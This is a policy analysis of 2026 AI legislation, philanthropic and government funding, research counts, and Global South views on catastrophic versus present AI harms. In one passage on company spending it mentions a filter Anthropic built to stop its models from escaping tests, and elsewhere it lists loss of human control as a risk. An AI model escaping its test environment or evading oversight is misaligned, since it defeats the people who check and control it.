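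Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and their senators began planning for the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced. In a letter of November 19, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was moving too slowly and proposed a special committee on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, promised mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

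### More laws or more bills?

Individual bills on present harms don't necessarily pass easily, even though many have become law. State legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, a success rate of at most 14%. MultiState estimates that under 15% of all state bills usually pass, and its figures for AI bills in 2025 work out to 12%. Brennen found that only a handful of states introduced frontier-risk bills in 2026, and one of those bills passed. The numbers are too small to compare precisely, but they aren't evidence that a frontier-risk bill is much less likely to pass than a chatbot bill.

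Legislators have good reasons to write more bills on deepfakes, which explains part of the gap. A state's criminal law mainly protects people in that state, so each of the 50 states may want its own deepfake law. A frontier-risk law applies to a few companies that sell the same models everywhere, so once California has made them publish their safety plans, people in Ohio can read the plans too. A second or third state's law adds much less unless it requires something new, as Illinois's did with audits.

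Counting laws therefore exaggerates the difference between the two subjects. But that doesn't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 succeeded, or why Congress has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act but no frontier-risk law.

### Testing the explanations

People who follow AI policy have offered several explanations for the success of deepfake and chatbot laws. These laws help victims whom voters can picture, attract support from both parties, require only a few specific things of companies, and often extend existing criminal offenses. Frontier-risk laws face opposition from wealthy companies and address a danger that many lawmakers doubt. Most of these explanations fit the TAKE IT DOWN Act and SB 1047 equally well, so we can't tell from those two cases which ones matter. The table adds cases that can distinguish between them.

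| Measure | Victims voters can picture | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Remove a reported image within 48 hours | Became law in 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | Pay damages to victims of sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate in January 2026, not law by August |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Yes | Take reasonable care to protect minors | Not law by August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Yes | Disclose that a chatbot is AI, plan for talk of suicide | Became law in 2025 |
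| Colorado AI Act | Rarely | Take reasonable care to avoid discrimination | Became law in 2024, then delayed, stayed and cut back |
| California SB 1047 | No | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Became law in 2025 |

Identifiable victims clearly help a bill, but they don't guarantee that it passes. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot, campaigned for SB 243. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths also campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators first introduced in 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The bill's history suggests that support from both parties isn't enough either.

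In June 2026 the House passed a package of child-safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) also identified this duty as the main point of disagreement. On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version, the Kids Online Safety Act, which then moved to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee also advanced three other child-safety proposals, and the four together also covered AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Kids Online Safety Act had wide support and addressed harms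 with visible victims, but more than four years after its introduction it was still held up by a dispute over how much to require of companies.

A duty of care is hard to pass because it is open-ended. A platform can tell whether it has removed an image within 48 hours, but if it must take reasonable care to protect children, it has to guess what a court will later consider reasonable, and a wrong guess could be expensive. SB 1047, Colorado's law and the stalled Senate draft on catastrophic risk all include the same kind of duty. SB 53 became law after Wiener replaced the duty with specific tasks.

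Colorado's AI Act is the most useful case here because it addressed a present harm rather than extinction. It targeted discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it placed duties on companies that build or use them. Lawmakers passed it in 2024, later postponed it until June 2026, and scaled it back significantly in 2026 after a court stayed its enforcement. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, when states passed at least six narrower laws on health insurers' use of AI.

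Colorado's law fared worse than SB 53 even though it addressed discrimination, a documented harm, which suggests that doubt about catastrophe is not the main obstacle to AI regulation. The breadth of the two laws better explains the difference. Colorado's would have affected employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state, while SB 53 places most of its duties on a few large developers. Narrow scope is an advantage for frontier-risk laws. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models.

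On October 13, 2025, California Governor Newsom signed one child-safety bill, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He worried that companies could comply only by keeping minors off the products altogether. Both bills were meant to protect the same children and reached him in the same session, so the most obvious reason for the different results is the scope of their duties.

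Fit with existing criminal law only partly explains why these laws passed more easily. It does make many deepfake bills easy to write. A Utah law, for example, clarifies that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. But laws that require chatbots to identify themselves passed in 14 states, and they are not extensions of criminal law. The DEFIANCE Act would make a modest addition to American law by letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills, still listed it at that stage in August.

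Nearly every explanation, including the one about narrow duties, has trouble accounting for the DEFIANCE Act, which stalled even though it addresses a harm with visible victims and places no duties on AI companies that don't make or share the images themselves. The simplest explanation is that most bills in Congress stall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also had a rare advantage, because the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it and the president was eager to sign it.

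### Lobbying and doubt

The effect of broad duties is hard to separate from that of lobbying, since companies fight broad duties hardest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and other developers opposed it less strongly. Newsom may have signed SB 53 because it was a better law, or because fewer companies were asking him not to. A fair test would need a broad bill that the industry accepted or a narrow one that it fought, and none of these cases is clearly either.

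Still, companies consider more than cost when deciding which laws to oppose. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to run a removal system around the clock, and Meta and Snap supported it anyway. No platform wants to defend hosting sexual images of teenagers. Identifiable victims may therefore help these laws pass partly by making it embarrassing for companies to oppose them.

Doubt about catastrophic risk has probably kept many legislators from writing frontier-risk bills, which would help explain why only a handful of states considered them in 2026. That doubt explains less about what happened to the bills that were written. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He may have said so out of politeness, but he later signed SB 53.

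The Senate negotiators were also no longer debating whether the risk was serious enough for a law. Cruz wrote publicly that he was working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The remaining disputes included how much power the government should have and who would test the models. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the proposals in Congress would also override some state laws, which gives governors, state legislators and consumer groups a reason to oppose them even if they take the risk seriously.

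In September 2026 the danger became more visible, with identifiable victims such as Hugging Face. Even so, neither chamber had voted on a major frontier-risk bill when the House left to campaign. The attacks came only a few months before an election, so this is a weak test of whether visible harm helps such bills, and the 2027 session will be a better one.

### Did one kind of bill take the other's place?

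In the clearest case of displacement in Congress, a present harm displaced AI legislation, which counts against the distraction argument. According to Stan, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI that he had scheduled before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. The displaced legislation may have included the negotiators' catastrophic-risk bill.

It is unclear how much child safety set back the frontier-risk bill. In late September, Cruz said that Republicans and Democrats still disagreed about the bill's contents, so an August session might have achieved nothing. Cruz may also have preferred to blame the calendar for a delay he needed anyway. Child safety delayed the bill by a few weeks at most, but those weeks mattered because Congress then left for the election.

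In none of the cases here did a frontier-risk bill displace a bill on bias, deepfakes or jobs. On September 16, at the height of the alarm about extinction, the House passed a bill on household electricity costs, which asks state regulators to consider charging data centers in full for the new power they need. The House did not take up the FRONTIER Act that week.

California's 2025 session is a better test, because the same people considered both frontier-risk and child-safety bills. Lawmakers passed SB 53, on frontier risk, and SB 243, on child safety, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have prevented employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. Signing SB 53 didn't stop him from signing SB 7, since a governor can sign any number of bills. He objected that SB 7 was too broad, the same objection he made to AB 1064, another child-safety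 bill.

New York and Illinois look similar. New York passed its companion-chatbot law in the same year as the RAISE Act, and Illinois banned AI therapists in 2025 and passed SB 315 the next year. All three states with frontier-risk laws had therefore regulated chatbots too, which we wouldn't expect if one kind of law usually replaced the other. This pattern doesn't show that one kind encouraged the other, since all three are Democratic states that regulate many industries heavily. One kind may also have displaced some bills of the other kind without our seeing it, because we have no record of bills that legislators' staff never had time to draft.

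Preemption threatens laws on present harms more directly than competition for time does, because a federal frontier-risk law could cancel them outright. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, says the draft Great American AI Act would trade away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

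The FRONTIER Act addresses much of that objection. According to the summary from Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only when those duties concern catastrophic risk from frontier models, so states could still regulate companion chatbots or biased hiring software. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but its drafters had not said which ones when its terms became public in September.

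## Counting money and research effort

Budgets might show one cause displacing the other even when a legislature's record doesn't, because a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other. Charitable donors now appear to give several times as much to prevent an AI catastrophe as to reduce present AI harms, and the gap grew quickly in 2026. But the two causes get most of their money from different donors, and the totals leave out nearly everything that AI companies and law enforcement agencies spend.

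### What donors give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety and security more than doubled in 2025 and were on track to nearly triple in 2026, to over $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone. One reason it gives is that many experts, including the head of its AI safety grantmaking, now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected.

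A commitment counted in one year can fund work over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Together these grants would add about $138 million to a count of 2026 commitments but fund about $58 million of work a year. If grants have become longer, the jump in commitments from 2025 exaggerates how much more researchers can spend each year.

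Estimates for all the catastrophic-risk funders together are rougher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders whose figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. It warns that some money is counted twice because some funders give to others. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, it doubled the growth from the first half of 2026. It also puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million, perhaps because the two figures cover different grants.

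The largest pledge on the other side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The extinction warnings of spring 2023 did not stop such pledges. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for present harms, without a timeline.

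Very little of the $500 million has been publicly accounted for so far. Part of it goes through a pooled fund, which awarded its first $8 million in May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The AI Now Institute and DAIR received $500,000 each. The fund set aside another $10 million for community-led projects, with applications open until October 21 (Humanity AI, 2026). The ten foundations also make their own grants that count toward the pledge, but MacArthur's announcement does not break the total down by foundation or separate new money from grants they would have made anyway. Comparing the $8 million with Coefficient's $1 billion would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap.

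### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, has one of the clearest government budgets. The science and technology ministry planned to cut it from £66 million to £60 million a year and hold it there until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). The ministry cautions that its plans are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

These figures were soon out of date. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, over an unspecified number of years. The money would raise the institute's planned annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple it for one year if spent all at once.

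The same package included £10 million a year to study how AI will affect jobs. The government thus funded both concerns, though far from equally. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the itemized spending to £621 million, of which £415 million goes to four security programs: the institute, a biosecurity initiative and two cyber defense projects. But better cyber defense also protects hospitals and banks from ordinary criminals, so not all of the £415 million should count as spending on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models, though supplying these credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value.

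Public research grants are even harder to divide between present harms and catastrophic risk. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. Its strategy includes research on explainable AI and on systems that keep a human involved in decisions, which could help a rejected loan applicant or someone supervising a dangerous model. It also includes plenty of research that has little to do with either.

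Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. federal office that tests AI models, a basis in law and authorize its funding. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill, so a total of money spent should not include authorized amounts.

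The table keeps promises and plans apart from awards.

| Funder or program | Main concern | Amount | Period or date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | Catastrophic risk | $168M | 2024 | Committed, some over several years |
| Same | Catastrophic risk | $351M | 2025 | Committed, some over several years |
| Same | Catastrophic risk | Over $1B | 2026 | Expected commitments |
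| Humanity AI, all members | Mostly present harms | $500M | Five years from October 2025 | Pledged |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | Mostly present harms | $8M | May 2026 | Awarded |
| Humanity AI, open call | Mostly present harms | $10M | September 2026 | Set aside for applicants |
| UK AI Security Institute | Catastrophic risk and security | £66M | 2025/26 | Planned annual budget |
| Same | Catastrophic risk and security | £240M | Four years from 2026/27 | Planned total |
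| Same | Catastrophic risk and security | £120M | October 2026, period not given | Announced addition |
| UK research on AI and jobs | Present harms | £10M a year | October 2026 | Announced |
| UKRI, all AI research | Both and neither | £1.6B | 2026–2030 | Committed |

### Spending that has no AI label

When a government prosecutes a scammer for cloning someone's voice, it spends money on a present AI harm but probably records the spending as police work. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $11.5 billion for the FBI to investigate financial fraud, violent gangs, child predators, spies and terrorists. The share that would go to fraud involving AI is unknown, but 1% would be $115 million, more than an average year of Humanity AI's pledge. The same bill funds the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces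 the law against discrimination in hiring.

Leaving out agencies' general budgets also understates spending to prevent catastrophe, since the FBI's counterterrorism agents might catch someone using AI to make a weapon. The omission probably matters more for present harms, because these agencies routinely handle fraud and discrimination.

AI companies mostly do not disclose what they spend on present harms or catastrophic risk. Even if they did, they would have to decide how to classify much of the work. The filter that Anthropic built to stop its models from escaping tests protects real websites now, and it is also practice for controlling more dangerous models. Engineers who make a chatbot refuse harmful requests may be blocking both scammers and would-be terrorists. Totals that leave out the companies may therefore miss much of the work on both concerns, and outsiders cannot tell which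 total would rise more if that work were included.

### What the paper counts measure

Academic papers are easier to find than budgets, but researchers still have to decide how to classify them. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", "interpretability" and "AI robustness", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", "deepfakes" and "labor rights". They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject.

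That left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to class 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. By this measure the two fields are almost the same size, whereas their philanthropic totals differ sharply. The choice of conferences affects the balance. FAccT and AIES, which are devoted largely to ethics, supplied 1,349 of the papers. The count excludes journals, preprints and the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

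Robustness research shows how much these counts depend on labels. It aims to keep AI systems working when their inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool them. A driverless car that misreads a damaged stop sign can kill someone today, and techniques similar to those that prevent such errors might stop an attacker from tricking a future model into designing a pathogen. Roytburg and Miller classify robustness as safety research but do not report how many papers it accounts for. Suppose it accounts for 1,000 of the purely safety papers.

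| Treatment of the 1,000 papers | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Ethics papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as safety | 2,874 | 2,959 | 1.03 |
| Leave them out because they serve both | 1,874 | 2,959 | 1.58 |
| Count them as ethics | 1,874 | 3,959 | 2.11 |

The ratio between the fields goes from equal to more than two to one, even though the papers themselves haven't changed. Funding counts can shift in the same way if a funder calls its robustness grants "AI safety" and a critic counts all of them as spending to prevent extinction.

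Such a critic would be making the mistake that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to correct in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, 383 remained.

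Of the eight types of risk, the most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data or corrupted images. The least common was undesirable behavior, which included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction. This is true of the peer-reviewed research they studied, but their method made that result more likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it was bound to find many papers about messy data. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where people who worry about loss of control often publish.

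Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose a broader definition of "safety" that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, such as work on bias, privacy and job loss. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Under their definition, most of the ethics papers would also be safety papers, so nobody could compare the two categories. Researchers could still compare work on present harms with work on catastrophic risk, but they would have to read each paper and judge which harm it addresses.

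### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller also studied who writes papers with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Roytburg and Miller see this as evidence of a deep split between safety and ethics. The split looks shallower given that about 51% of these authors had keywords from both fields in their papers.

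Another test traced chains of co-authors. Chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. When the labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore seems to come from how academics collaborate in general. The fields do have separate circles, but many researchers could work in either.

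### Did any funder switch?

None of these figures shows a funder moving money from present harms to catastrophic risk, or the reverse. The lists of donors hardly overlap. None of Humanity AI's ten founding members is among the 11 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Ford and MacArthur supported groups such as DAIR before 2023 and joined a much larger pledge afterward. If Coefficient had never taken up AI safety, its money might well have gone to its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare. It says it is also increasing its giving to both.

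Coefficient also spends a little on less catastrophic effects of AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's offer of $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The offer is at most 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety and security in 2026, and appears to be in addition to that work.

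The OpenAI Foundation offers a better test of displacement, because it funds both AI safety and community groups. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. Its grants to community groups did not shrink in the meantime. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October, after launching a fund of the same size the year before. These grants still fell as a share of its giving, and they might have grown without the safety program. They are also a poor measure of concern about present harms, because they mainly help nonprofits explore uses for AI. Some of the $250 million could do more to address present harms, since the safety program covers AI's effects on young people.

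Donors who have not yet chosen a cause could change how funding is divided. Coefficient is planning for a possible surge in donations, and is expanding partly so that AI safety groups will be ready to use the money. Groups that work on bias or labor could keep all their existing grants and still lose these donors if they are too small to absorb large gifts.

Governments can move money between the two concerns more easily than foundations with fixed missions can. The British Treasury could have spent part of the £120 million for the AI Security Institute on its research into jobs. In the United States, one bill funds both the Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing center, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the total at $81.06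 billion and describes balancing competing priorities with limited resources. But an extra dollar for AI testing could just as easily come from weather satellites or space exploration as from civil rights enforcement.

Researchers may be able to move between the two fields even if the donors' money never could. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, and it says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Some people who accept those salaries may leave research on bias, a loss that a table of grants would not show. Others will come from AI companies, where Coefficient is looking for people to start new safety organizations. Nobody appears to have counted how many come from each.

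## Priorities and objections from the Global South

Most funders of work on AI risk are in rich countries, as are most of the companies that build frontier models. Governments in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) often worry first that AI will enrich other countries and leave theirs as customers. That worry doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because a country can suffer from too little AI as well as from harmful AI.

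### What governments ask for

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. Much of it concerns what the continent lacks. About 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, all the world's supercomputers were in 30 countries, and developers had too little data to build speech recognition for many African languages. The African Union wants data centers, computing power, local-language datasets, training and a larger role in writing global rules. It would prefer to raise most of the money within Africa to keep control of the results. The strategy's list of risks includes bias, job loss, surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge, the last of which American lists rarely mention.

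India's government favors lighter regulation. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists "innovation over restraint" among seven principles and argues that existing laws can address many of AI's risks. The government has also gathered more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and aims to reach 100,000. It subsidizes their use.

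Brazilian senators put legal rights first. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe a bill that would let people demand an explanation of a high-risk system's decision, contest it and have a human review it. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons and software, similar to the scoring system ProPublica studied, that uses people's traits or past behavior to predict whether they will reoffend. Zanatta and Rielli's organization, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the bill and campaigned for it. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024. As of August 2026, the lower house had not scheduled a vote, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

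Rights and investment can also conflict within one country. The senator in charge of Brazil's AI bill removed provisions on mass layoffs at the request of the country's main industry confederation. The bill would make companies pay for copyrighted works they use to train commercial AI. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports that technology companies expect this to push training abroad and undermine R$23 billion ($4.1 billion) of government investment in AI. The companies have a financial interest in persuading lawmakers of this, but a country competing for data centers can't easily ignore the threat.

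The UN General Assembly found some common ground in July 2024 when it adopted a resolution that China proposed, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. In it, member states call for money, training, multilingual training data and a meaningful role for developing countries in AI governance, but do not mention catastrophe. They encourage the transfer of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so its owners can refuse.

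The resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to criticize a proposed American rule against some investments in Chinese AI. The phrase therefore suits both poorer countries that want to buy chips and China in its rivalry with the United States.

### Objections to talk of extinction

One objection is that a few people in rich countries have treated their own fears as everyone's. In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png argued that AI governance initiatives overlook the unequal power of North and South, and that people in the South should help work out what AI's risks mean in their own conditions. By this argument, the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI named a "global priority" that only some of the world's people had chosen, even though extinction would kill everyone.

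Png's complaint also covers the initiatives that made privacy and bias central to AI ethics. A bias test that uses American racial categories may miss caste discrimination in India. The objection therefore supports letting more people set the agenda, but they may not prioritize the same present harms as American critics.

A second objection concerns the people who label data. Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru argued in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the public associates AI with doomsday movies and sentient chatbots, and overlooks the underpaid workers AI depends on. The Kenyans who labeled descriptions of violence for ChatGPT's filter are the best-known example.

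For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada studied three labeling platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 instruction documents, observed the work, and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They found that the instructions imposed the clients' view of how to classify the world. Workers who depended on the income had little freedom to question the instructions, and performance scores reduced that freedom further. Four cases can't show how common these conditions are, but they show how poverty can keep workers quiet. The study predates the extinction warnings of 2023, so those warnings did not cause the conditions it describes, though it is unknown whether they later delayed any improvement.

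Governments may see data annotation as an opportunity. India has a network of 570 labs in its smaller cities that teach annotation and other AI skills.

The third objection is about dependence. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported Western AI holds back local products and leaves Africa reliant on Western software and infrastructure. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in July 2026 that where skills and institutions are missing, AI can leave communities dependent on systems that others built without them in mind (UN News, 2026).

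Neither was arguing about extinction, but some measures against catastrophe could make this dependence worse. If governments decided that powerful models were too dangerous to release openly, a university in Nairobi that now downloads a model would have to rent one from a foreign company. Export controls on chips could have the same effect. This is a serious drawback of such controls and adds to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against them. A law like California's SB 53 doesn't have this drawback, because it makes developers publish their safety plans without restricting Kenyan users' access to models.

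Poorer countries would depend on foreign AI even without warnings of human extinction. *UN's first global AI science panel* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The international AI summits moved from catastrophic risk toward access and growth within three years.

| Summit | Who endorsed its statement | On catastrophic risk | On inclusion |
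|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support for building AI capacity in developing countries |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Ministers' plans to address severe risks, including weapons and loss of human oversight | A goal alongside safety and innovation |
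| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | No mention, though it commends the earlier summits | A main theme, with sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No mention | The main theme, covering access, skills and growth |

The New Delhi figures come from the list of names in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026). Other sources give slightly different totals, such as 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia, 2026), perhaps because more endorsements arrived later.

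The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening an agenda that had emphasized frontier risks at all three earlier summits. But the change was already visible at the Paris summit, which a rich country hosted, though India co-chaired it.

Both hosts were courting data center builders, so they had commercial reasons to talk about AI's opportunities and little reason to open with a warning about it. France announced €109 billion of AI investment around its summit. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from India's summit at $200 billion. India's technology minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

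Southern governments had, however, been asking for much of this before either summit. The African Union adopted its strategy, and the General Assembly its resolution, seven months before the Paris summit. Both explanations therefore have some support, but the New Delhi declaration's omissions favor the commercial one. The declaration includes access to computing, training and locally relevant innovation, but it does not mention local languages, technology transfer, the people who label data, or a larger role for poorer countries in making rules. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains no funding commitments.

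Rich countries as well as Southern governments helped to drop catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, and Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, complained that the statement did not do enough on national security. Both countries then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which recognizes only in general terms that the security of AI systems matters.

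### Southern support for work on catastrophic risk

The main reply to these objections is that poorer countries could suffer most from a global catastrophe short of extinction, because they have fewer hospitals and less money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Poorer countries also have almost no say over frontier developers, since a regulator in Nigeria can't inspect a model that a company is still training in California.

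This gives Southern governments a good reason to demand safety from the countries where AI developers are based, but a weaker reason to spend their own health budgets on AI research, since that money could buy malaria nets.

Some Southern researchers want their governments to do more than make demands. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), who work with the ILINA Program, a research group in Kenya, assume that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, they argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore (which they count as Southern, though it is rich) could affect whether it happens, not only the United States, China and Europe.

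Abungu and colleagues argue that some Southern countries have supercomputers or data centers that could train advanced AI models, and that their programmers can adapt openly released models, perhaps into more dangerous ones. They would require anyone who adapts the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency, and to get approval before release if the risks are severe. They concede that this needs well-staffed agencies, which most Southern countries lack.

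Another reason is that developers train models on human feedback. People, some of them in the Global South, rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Combined with Miceli and Posada's findings, this suggests that better working conditions could also make AI safer, though neither group of researchers tested that. Workers who can't safely question a bad instruction are less able to prevent it from affecting what a model learns.

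Southern governments also have experience in changing global rules. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India's prime minister argued that rich countries should cut emissions most and leave poorer ones room to grow. The final agreement said that developed countries should take the lead with absolute targets, and only encouraged developing countries to move toward them. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if Southern governments came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. India's preference for innovation over restraint suggests its government already does. That would make it harder to persuade India to accept limits on frontier models, unless rich countries accepted stricter ones first.

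Catastrophic risk appears in Southern governments' plans. The African Union wants its commission to lead Africa's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI" and to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security. It also warns that military AI could wrongly predict an attack and provoke one. India's Press Information Bureau lists loss of control among AI's risks and reports a recommendation for mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley declaration, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

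These examples show that some governments outside the rich countries care about catastrophic risk, but not that they treat it as a high priority. The African Union's phrase about existential risks appears in one recommendation of a strategy more than 60 pages long. Brazil's bill defines systemic risk as harm to fundamental rights, which may or may not include the harms that frontier-risk laws are meant to prevent.

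The UN now gives poorer countries a more regular place in discussions of AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, according to Fudan University. The UN says governments have been relying on evidence that may not reflect local conditions. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, with Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs (United Nations, 2026).

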